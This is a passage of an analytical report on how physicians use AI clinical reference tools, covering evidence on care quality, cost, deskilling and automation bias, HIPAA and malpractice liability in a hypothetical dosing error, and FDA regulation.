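One reason is that many of the doctors hardly used GPT-5.4. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts also contained many appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own.

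This result doesn't mean doctors should copy everything the model suggests. The scoring rewards complete plans, and the researchers used eight language models to list the possible actions, so the scoring may favor the thorough lists that models tend to write. A doctor may also have had good reasons for leaving something out. Unlike trials of automation bias, the study doesn't isolate the effect of wrong advice.

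The results of an earlier trial were in the same direction. In it, 67 attending physicians and 25 residents worked on five complex cases based on real patients, and were randomly assigned to use either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the doctors with GPT-4 performed significantly better. GPT-4 on its own did about as well as the doctors who used it.

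AI also does well at diagnosis from written records. A study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026 and summarized by epocrates, used 76 emergency department cases. From the information available when patients first arrived, the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases (51 of 76), compared with 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42) for physicians. The physicians worked without the model, so the result doesn't show how much it would have helped them.

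All of these studies used written cases. Lazarus wrote that, according to the NOHARM researchers, doctors with AI give better care. The doctors in that experiment did write better plans, but they never met the patients.

### The cost of following the advice

More complete care plans often cost more. In *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues compared AI care plans with those of the doctors who had treated the patients. They had 24 AI systems write plans from 200 anonymized notes on outpatient and emergency visits, then priced the plans at 2026 Medicare rates. Plans from the 20 general-purpose models averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Averages for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599.

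Diagnostic tests cost $176 per visit in the AI plans and $71 in the physicians' plans, which accounts for $105 of the $217 gap. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) attributes about as much of the gap to specialist referrals. Systems built for medicine did not recommend less expensive care than general-purpose ones.

Doctors ordered no tests at 133 visits (66.5%), and much of the extra testing came at these visits. AI added tests at 45% to 79% of them, depending on the system, often a standard set of blood tests. Telling the systems to be careful with money narrowed the gap with the doctors but didn't close it.

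The comparison probably overstates the waste. The doctors had examined the patients, so they could rule out possibilities that the models couldn't from a note alone. A doctor's note may also leave out something the doctor did order. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had omitted, so part of the extra $217 would have paid for better care.

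The authors compare the AI plans to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A model does not face lawsuits, but benchmarks like NOHARM give developers a reason to build models that recommend more care. The physicians who rated the actions in NOHARM were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. A routine blood count for a healthy-looking patient could therefore help a plan's NOHARM score, or hurt it only slightly, and still add to the excess cost in the other study.

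The $217 is spent only if a doctor orders something. The physicians in the NOHARM experiment ignored many of the model's suggestions, which made their plans less complete but would also have kept costs down. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following its every recommendation for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

### Whether patients do better

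Studies in working clinics are much rarer than tests on written cases. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) describes a study at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the feedback.

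Neither result shows that the new prescriptions were better. To find out, the researchers had physicians at the clinics examine the same patients and assess the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. They also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. The findings from these checks are unconfirmed, but the method is clearly better than having experts read the records afterwards, as two earlier clinic studies did. If a health worker never asks about a fever, the record won't include it, and a plan that ignores it will look sensible to an expert who has only the record. The physicians in Kano could find the fever themselves by taking the patient's temperature.

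A correct diagnosis and a suitable prescription do not guarantee a better outcome for the patient. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence" to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. Rodman doubts that anyone expects reference material to affect outcomes. That is a fair point about a doctor checking a half-remembered dose, but it is less convincing for a product whose users ask mostly about clinical decisions and whose answers may change what they prescribe.

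A convincing trial would have to be very large. If AI reduced the share of patients with a serious complication from 2% to 1.8%, a worthwhile benefit, researchers would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more if they assigned whole clinics to use AI or go without, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

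## Whether AI use weakens doctors' and trainees' skills

Physicians in Doximity's November survey worried about AI's effect on trainees, Vaidya reported. In figures the AMA published in March, 88% of the 1,163 physicians who answered a question about skill loss were at least mildly concerned. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, 40% about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves.

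Overconfidence may explain some of the gap between 70% and 28%. Respondents worried more about their colleagues than about themselves, although the average respondent should be at about the same risk as the average colleague. Those answers could still be consistent if respondents were worried about a few colleagues who rely on AI too heavily. But most of the gap is between colleagues and trainees, and overconfidence can't easily explain that, because respondents were judging other people in both cases. They may think that doctors who trained before AI can fall back on skills they learned without it.

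In *AI made me a better doctor*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident about keeping up with facts that keep changing. AI helps her with the latter. Her students and residents haven't mastered the work yet.

Doctors early in their careers were more worried about their own skills (35%) than those with over 30 years in practice (21%). That fits Bedard's argument, but doctors close to retirement also have less time left to lose skills.

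### Three different problems

The AMA asked about "loss of skills", which doesn't cover residents who never learn a skill or doctors who follow bad advice from AI without having lost any skill.

Endoscopists can examine the lining of the bowel for growths with software that draws a box around anything suspicious. After some months of using it, an experienced endoscopist may search less carefully when the software is off, which would be the loss of a practised skill.

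A resident who admits a patient with low blood sodium has to work out whether the cause is a drug, heart failure or a hormone problem. If a clinical reference tool lists the likely causes and the next tests every time, the resident may finish training without learning to work them out alone.

An example of automation bias would be a doctor who asks an AI tool for the dose of a blood thinner and prescribes the standard dose it gives, even though kidney results on the same screen show that the patient needs less. Without the tool, the doctor might have chosen the right dose.

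Lost skills, skills never learned, and automation bias each need a different kind of study. To detect a lost skill, researchers can take the AI away and compare doctors with their own earlier results. Residents have no earlier results, so researchers need to compare them with residents who trained without AI. To detect automation bias, researchers need to observe doctors while they are using AI that gives wrong answers.

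### Colonoscopy with the software off

The best-known evidence of lost skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026). Four Polish endoscopy centers introduced AI detection software but still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

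If AI caused that fall, then in about one procedure in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier. The margin of error is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers also did not assign the software to patients at random. If the centers tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The fall persisted after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences.

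In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software, and found no lasting loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
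| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count procedures that found an adenoma, and the Norwegian ones count those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the countries' rates aren't directly comparable.

Timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. That would be of little help to a hospital that intends to keep its software, because its doctors would work without it only when it failed.

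The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The result also doesn't rule out a real loss of skill, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23% and the measure ignores polyps under 5 mm. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps more often at the end and three less often.

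Even if the Polish result is right, patients might be better off overall. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic whose detection rate rose 14 points with the software on and fell 6 points with it off would have a higher overall rate if it used the software for more than about 30% of its patients. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different doctors.

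These studies are only indirect evidence about using AI for literature searches and treatment questions. Detection software runs throughout the examination, while a doctor uses a reference tool only when they have a question. The average physician on OpenEvidence asks fewer than two questions per working day. Spotting a flat growth also takes sustained visual attention, whereas treating pneumonia takes knowledge and judgment. The Polish study makes it more plausible that doctors get worse at work they share with a machine, but we can't use it to estimate how much a doctor's knowledge of drugs would decline.

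### What trainees learn

The seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors provide one of the few measurements of learning, rather than opinions about it. Each had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The software clearly helped them while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The group's detection rate rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% in the last phase, without the software, but a change in who did the colonoscopies could explain most of that rise. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer each in the last phase, so the other four counted for more. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would still have finished at about 35.8%. Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely.

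So the software improved these doctors' work but taught them little that lasted. It may even have slowed their learning, since an average of about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice alone. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so we can't tell whether the software had this effect.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did have a comparison group. The study looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and reported that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The size of the improvement is unconfirmed. With only six people, one unusually talented trainee could account for much of the reported improvement.

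Neither study tested open-ended diagnosis, such as a resident working out why a patient's sodium is low. When AI draws a box on a screen to show trainees where to look, they still judge for themselves what is there, whereas a language model gives them a conclusion that may take much the same reasoning to check as to reach. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls it an untested hypothesis. If it is right, trainees could learn less from a chatbot than the colonoscopy results suggest.

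Residents and fellows are heavy users of OpenEvidence. *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) reports that internal medicine program directors describe inconsistent teaching about AI, even as residents adopt the tools informally. These findings are a reason to study the residents, but they don't show that residents are learning less medicine.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

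There is more evidence on automation bias, some of it from tasks close to what doctors do with a reference tool. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions, both unaided and with help from a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

The citations made the physicians more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was right, physicians adopted its recommendation 77% of the time if at least one source supported it and 34% otherwise. When the model was wrong, they resisted its recommendation 35% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 92% otherwise.

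With a supporting citation, physicians were therefore 43 percentage points more likely to accept good advice and 57 points less likely to resist bad advice. On those figures, citations would do more good than harm only if the model were right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the doctor disagreed and one of them was right. A good model may well be right that often. But the physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may have judged more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

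In a randomized trial that Sánchez summarizes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For three of the cases, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice to one group. That group reasoned less accurately, although the size of the difference is unconfirmed. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training did not fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Most US doctors have probably had less training. In the AMA's survey, 27% had none from any source, and only 11% of the rest had "a lot".

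The most striking results come from a study in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

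*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' readings of samples with and without a working AI system. This is a more realistic test than one using software that is wrong 30% of the time, which no hospital would knowingly buy. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and in 12 of those 120, a pathologist made an error by adopting its answer. Overall, readings improved with the AI more often than they got worse.

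How often a reference tool would mislead physicians depends heavily on which of these studies it resembles. In the earlier example with a 3% error rate, a physician received about 13 wrong answers a year. That physician would be misled about once a year at the pathologists' rate, and nearly nine times a year at the rate for wrong answers with a supporting citation. The second rate comes from a task much more like literature search, but the resulting estimate probably overstates the danger, because some errors would be trivial and some questions would have nothing to do with a patient.

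An AI's omissions can also mislead doctors. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a doctor who reads a fluent answer with no warning about kidney disease may likewise assume that none is needed.

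Explaining AI advice doesn't necessarily protect clinicians from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. When researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, the median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, but they evidently weren't copying its answers.

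### The case for looking things up

Doctors have always relied on textbooks and each other, and few people would call looking up a rare drug's dose deskilling. Some automation bias may just be trust in advice, whatever its source. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named.

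AI could also make doctors more skilled. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, according to Sánchez, and a reference tool can fill a gap when a doctor notices it. In the November survey, 81% of doctors said AI helps them learn, Yesil reported. But the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists kept little of the improvement they showed with AI.

AI teaching material also has to be correct. Experts reviewed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases and judged 56% sufficient, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do much better, but students are less able than experts to tell which summaries are inadequate.

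The comparison with textbooks works better for established doctors than for trainees. A textbook chapter on low blood sodium leaves the resident to decide which cause fits the patient, while a chatbot can also make that decision. Supervisors often ask residents who call for help, "What do you think it is?" before helping them. A reference tool could prompt residents for their own answer first, but a busy resident might switch to one that didn't.

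### A decisive study of trainees

Sullivan (2026), in *The real test of an AI tutor*, argues that an AI tutor should be judged by how learners perform without it, and that a good one makes clinicians think before they check. Researchers could test both ideas by randomly assigning residency programs to one of three rules for a year. Depending on the program, residents would use AI freely, write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, or use only conventional references.

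At the end, every resident would work through new cases without AI, to measure what they had learned, and then more cases with an AI set to make occasional errors at a realistic rate, to test whether they could catch them. A baseline test would help account for differences between programs, and a repeat test six months later would show whether any difference between the groups lasted. Ideally, supervisors who didn't know which group each resident was in would also watch them assess real patients, because written cases already list symptoms that a doctor would normally have to ask about.

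The study would need to be fairly large, but it would be feasible. If scores typically varied by 15 points between residents, researchers would need about 140 residents per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Because residents in the same program tend to have similar scores, the study might need about 280 per group, or 14 programs with 20 residents each.

Keeping the conventional group from using AI would be the hard part, since every resident has a phone. Usage logs would reveal some violations, but not the use of a private ChatGPT account. If researchers couldn't maintain that group, they could still compare unrestricted AI use with requiring residents to answer before consulting AI. They could then tell residency directors which of the two policies to adopt, but not whether AI weakens training overall.

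## Hospital rules and legal responsibility for AI use

In the November survey, 28% of doctors reported clear AI policies at work, compared with the 8% in Doximity's March report who called their institution's AI decision-making process clear and understood its policies. The questions differ, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily show progress. For example, a hospital might have firm rules for AI scribes but still be deciding on rules for chatbots. A doctor there could truthfully have called the process "still evolving" in the earlier survey, as 47% did, and reported clear policies in November, even if the hospital's rules hadn't changed.

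Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 21% of doctors knew of a published AI policy where they worked in 2026, up from 14% when the same question was asked in 2025. The 2026 survey included only 203 doctors, so chance could just about explain their increase, but the share also rose among nurses, from 26% to 36%.

In November, 28% of doctors called their policies clear, while only 21% knew of any policy in Wolters Kluwer's March survey. This is odd because a doctor has to know of a policy to find it clear. If awareness kept growing at the same pace, it would have risen about five points in those eight months, and sampling error could easily account for the remaining two or so.

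Like Doximity, Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in its findings. It argues in its report that human experts should validate the sources behind AI answers, and it markets UpToDate as offering that validation.

### What the policies contain

Wolters Kluwer asked the clinicians who knew of a policy what was in it. The last column is the percentage who gave each answer multiplied by 27%, the share of all doctors and nurses who knew of a policy.

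| What the clinician knew about | Of those aware of a policy | Of all clinicians (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| How privacy rules such as HIPAA apply to AI | 63% | 17% |
| Lists of approved and unapproved tools | 51% | 14% |
| Guidance on checking AI output | 35% | 9% |
| Division of responsibility between clinician and AI | 22% | 6% |

The middle column is probably based on only about 90 people, so each figure could be off by around ten points, but the order is still informative. Clinicians were much more likely to know the privacy rules than any guidance on whether to believe an answer. Most seem to have worked out their own habits, since 77% said they verify AI output, usually by checking a database such as UpToDate or clicking on the citations.

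### A wrong dose from an unapproved chatbot

Suppose a hospital doctor is treating an 81-year-old woman who has shingles and weak kidneys. The doctor uses a personal account to copy the patient's notes, including her name and record number, into a chatbot the hospital hasn't approved, and asks for the dose of valacyclovir, an antiviral drug. The chatbot gives the usual adult dose of 1 gram three times a day, but the right dose for kidneys as weak as hers is 1 gram once a day. The doctor prescribes the larger dose. The drug builds up in the patient's body, and she becomes confused, falls and breaks a hip.

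The doctor almost certainly violated HIPAA, the federal privacy law, by giving the chatbot the patient's information, whether or not the dose it gave was correct. Under HIPAA, a hospital can share identifiable patient information with a company that processes it on the hospital's behalf only after the company signs a contract to protect it, called a business associate agreement. A personal chatbot account doesn't come with one.

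The doctor could have asked the same question lawfully. HIPAA doesn't restrict information that contains none of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and exact dates, as long as nothing else in it would reveal who the patient is. A question about the valacyclovir dose for an 81-year-old with shingles and a given kidney test result contains none of them. Pasting in a whole note is much riskier, because a date or a relative's name is easy to overlook.

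The hospital would have to presume a breach and notify the patient within 60 days, unless it could show that the information was unlikely to have been compromised. The Department of Health and Human Services could fine the hospital, and the hospital would have to discipline the doctor under its own privacy rules. The patient can't sue under HIPAA. Some states' laws might let her sue over the disclosure, but that wouldn't compensate her for the broken hip.

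The doctor could also have violated state law. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment but requires them to tell their patients. A Texas doctor who didn't tell the woman would probably have broken that rule. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires a notice on AI-written messages to patients about their care, so it wouldn't apply to an answer that only the doctor saw.

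### Hospital policy and accreditation

If the hospital has a list of approved tools, the doctor has broken its policy and could face discipline. If the hospital has no list, or has one the doctor never saw, it has a weaker case for disciplining the doctor over the choice of tool, though the privacy violation remains.

No outside body requires a hospital to have such a list. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance's main principles include setting clear policies, testing tools locally before using them and monitoring their performance, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release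 Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as non-binding and also include data security and the reporting of safety events among its principles.

Local testing and monitoring would not have helped the woman with shingles, because the hospital didn't know that her doctor was using the chatbot. If the doctor reported the overdose and said that the dose came from the chatbot, the hospital could warn other staff, which might help the next patient. But a doctor who expects punishment for using the chatbot has a reason to leave that detail out.

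The Joint Commission has since started a certification program. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* says the program recognizes hospitals with adequate safeguards and monitoring. CHAI (2025) had announced that certification would be voluntary and open to more than 22,000 organizations. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the program assesses how an organization governs AI and doesn't certify individual products. A certified hospital could therefore approve a tool that gives incorrect information about valacyclovir.

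Approval would have solved the privacy problem, provided the hospital had signed the right contract. It wouldn't necessarily have corrected the dose.

### Device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but it doesn't regulate how doctors practice. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. If a company doesn't market its general-purpose model for treating patients, it can argue that the model isn't a device, even if thousands of doctors use it for that purpose.

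The rules matter more for products built for clinicians. Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The law firm Covington sets out the four conditions in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

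- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A clinical reference tool that answers the valacyclovir question meets the first three conditions fairly easily. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how it answers. A link to a table of doses for patients with kidney disease lets the doctor look up the right row, but an answer of only "1 gram three times a day" gives the doctor nothing to review.

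In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, which makes little sense for a question with one right answer. In January 2026, it said it would not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the tool meets the other conditions. Dosing questions often have only one appropriate answer. But Covington notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and that the guidance doesn't address AI or explain how the agency will treat chatbots for clinicians. It is also unclear where the FDA draws the line between AI scribes that only help with paperwork and those that offer clinical recommendations.

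The fourth condition's deeper weakness is that it protects patients only if doctors who can check an answer actually do so. In the study of 46 physicians described earlier, a citation that seemed to support wrong advice made them much less likely to resist it. A tool could satisfy the FDA by displaying its sources, and those sources could help mislead a busy doctor.

The FDA may yet write rules for these products. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya's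 *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for these devices' safety because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Even if the FDA agrees, that responsibility may not extend to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't legally a device.

### Malpractice

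To win a malpractice case, the woman would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and harmed her by doing so. She has a strong case because the drug's official label lists the reduced dose for patients with kidney disease, and a competent doctor would have looked it up.

Blaming the chatbot is unlikely to be much of a defense for a doctor whose patient is harmed. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a podcast in February that if AI recommends something other than the standard of care, the doctor follows it and the patient is harmed, "then by definition, the doctor has violated the standard of care" (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). If the patient does well, nobody sues. Anderson expects this imbalance to slow the use of AI in clinical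 decisions, because a doctor takes on legal risk by following unusual advice even when it is good.

Rejecting AI's advice can be risky too. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had members of the public read about a radiologist who was sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the sample sizes as 652 and 682. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case, one of which didn't mention AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

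*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the abnormality. They were more lenient towards the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

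These participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other before deciding. We also can't infer much from the study about the valacyclovir case, because image-reading software gives a second opinion on a scan that the radiologist has examined. The doctor there used a chatbot instead of the drug label, and jurors may be less forgiving of that.

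Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment with another hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the way the radiologist worked with AI affected how participants judged liability. Bettelheim reports that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit. Checking the label for a drug dose takes a minute or two and would also have prevented the injury.

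### Who answers for the harm

The doctor is most likely to be held responsible. If the hospital employs the doctor, it will usually be liable too, because employers are generally liable for negligence by staff doing their jobs, even staff who broke a rule. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, though. If the doctor is one, the woman might have to show that the hospital itself was careless, perhaps because it knew doctors were pasting notes into personal chatbot accounts and did nothing about it.

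The chatbot's maker is harder to sue. It would argue that it warned users not to rely on its answers for medical decisions and that a licensed doctor chose the dose. The woman could reply that she never agreed to the chatbot's terms of use. Her lawyers would want the chat history, because the case against the maker is much weaker if the doctor left out her kidney results than if the doctor pasted them in and the chatbot's answer didn't account for them.

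Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents exist on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. A Florida man has sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT that he says nearly killed him, accusing the company of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. If he wins, the ruling could help patients who consult a chatbot themselves, but it might do less for patients whose doctors consulted one.

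The public also consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins research summarized by Bettelheim.

In October, the AMA published a liability framework that would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which vendors can use to make their customers pay for claims against the vendor. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as building on the AMA's earlier guidance on how organizations should govern AI.

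Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

There is a good argument for moving some liability to developers, because a developer can correct an error for every user, while a doctor who learns from a lawsuit will check only their own next dose more carefully. But a law might protect doctors without making anyone else pay, which would leave the injured patient with nothing. Mandatory insurance for AI companies would partly address that risk. Protecting the doctor from liability would be hardest to justify in a case like this one, where the doctor chose an unapproved tool and skipped an easy check.

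### What physicians ask for

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians said validation of safety and efficacy was important for adopting AI, and 86% said the same of data privacy assurances. Their top priorities for regulation were clear liability for errors and monitoring of products after release.

Agreement was likely to be high because physicians could call these safeguards important without giving anything up. They might disagree more if they had to choose between a tool now and a validated one in 18 months. In the survey, 85% also said they want to be consulted about AI in their practice or be responsible for adopting it. Those are quite different requests, because a hospital could consult every doctor and still make all the decisions.

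In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 49% of doctors and 29% of patients wanted more significant consequences for using AI incorrectly or failing to protect personal data, both of which the doctor in the valacyclovir case did.

The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) wrote in August that there was no consensus on guidance about issues such as privacy and disclosure. According to epocrates, the ACP argues that local governance is essential while FDA review of AI devices remains limited. That leaves hospitals with a lot of work, and many of their doctors don't yet know what rules their hospitals have.

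### Whether doctors must consult AI

Some officials and companies now argue that the real failing is not using AI. On 29 September 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in Washington that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Littrell reports that an OpenAI executive who sells to governments made a similar claim at the same event, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor.

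The next day, six physician groups, including the AMA and the American College of Surgeons, issued a joint statement that named no one. They said that portraying AI as inherently better informed than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They argued that physicians ask questions, judge each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they give. The groups also said that AI has "tremendous potential".

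Both sides have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI would sell more if doctors had a legal duty to consult AI, and the physician groups represent the profession whose judgment Kennedy ranked below AI's.

Kennedy's practical argument is reasonable. He said a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which a physician can't read in a six-minute visit. AI systems have also outscored doctors on several tests with written cases. Earlier in September, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, concluded in JAMA that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians at the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not those physicians use AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations.

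But none of this makes it malpractice today to decide without AI. Courts judge doctors largely by what competent colleagues do, and they usually rely on expert witnesses to establish that. The November 2026 survey, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily, would be poor evidence that competent doctors use AI to make decisions, because the figure includes doctors who only use an AI scribe to write their notes. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but at different times in different places.

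A doctor who follows Kennedy's advice carelessly could also get into trouble. Pasting a thousand-page record into a personal chatbot account would be the same privacy violation as in the shingles case, on a larger scale.

### The case against restrictive rules

Many doctors think their hospitals are already too slow to adopt AI. In Offcall's poll, 81% were frustrated with their organization's approach to AI, including how quickly it was adopting the tools, and 71% said they had little or no influence over which ones it used, according to Fierce Healthcare. One respondent wrote that their hospital had been "evaluating AI tools" for two years and nothing had happened. Offcall's respondents were unusually keen on AI, so these percentages probably overstate frustration among doctors in general.

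The best argument against a strict policy is that it may push doctors toward the behavior it forbids. A hospital can block ChatGPT on its computers, but it can't easily stop a doctor from using it on a phone. If the hospital had offered a good approved tool instead, the doctor treating shingles would have had little reason to use a personal account, and the hospital could have monitored the answers. A ban can also harm patients if doctors lose access to advice that would have helped them catch mistakes.

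Offcall's results don't show that strict rules cause unapproved use. Doctors at hospitals with no rules might use personal accounts just as much. 80% of respondents called HIPAA security a major concern when adopting new AI platforms, which suggests that many would accept some delay for a tool they could use safely.

A hospital group could test whether providing an approved tool makes doctors less likely to put patient details into personal accounts. It could introduce the tool at some sites before others and survey doctors anonymously, before and after, about how often they do this. If the practice declined only where the tool was available, that would be a strong reason to approve tools faster.
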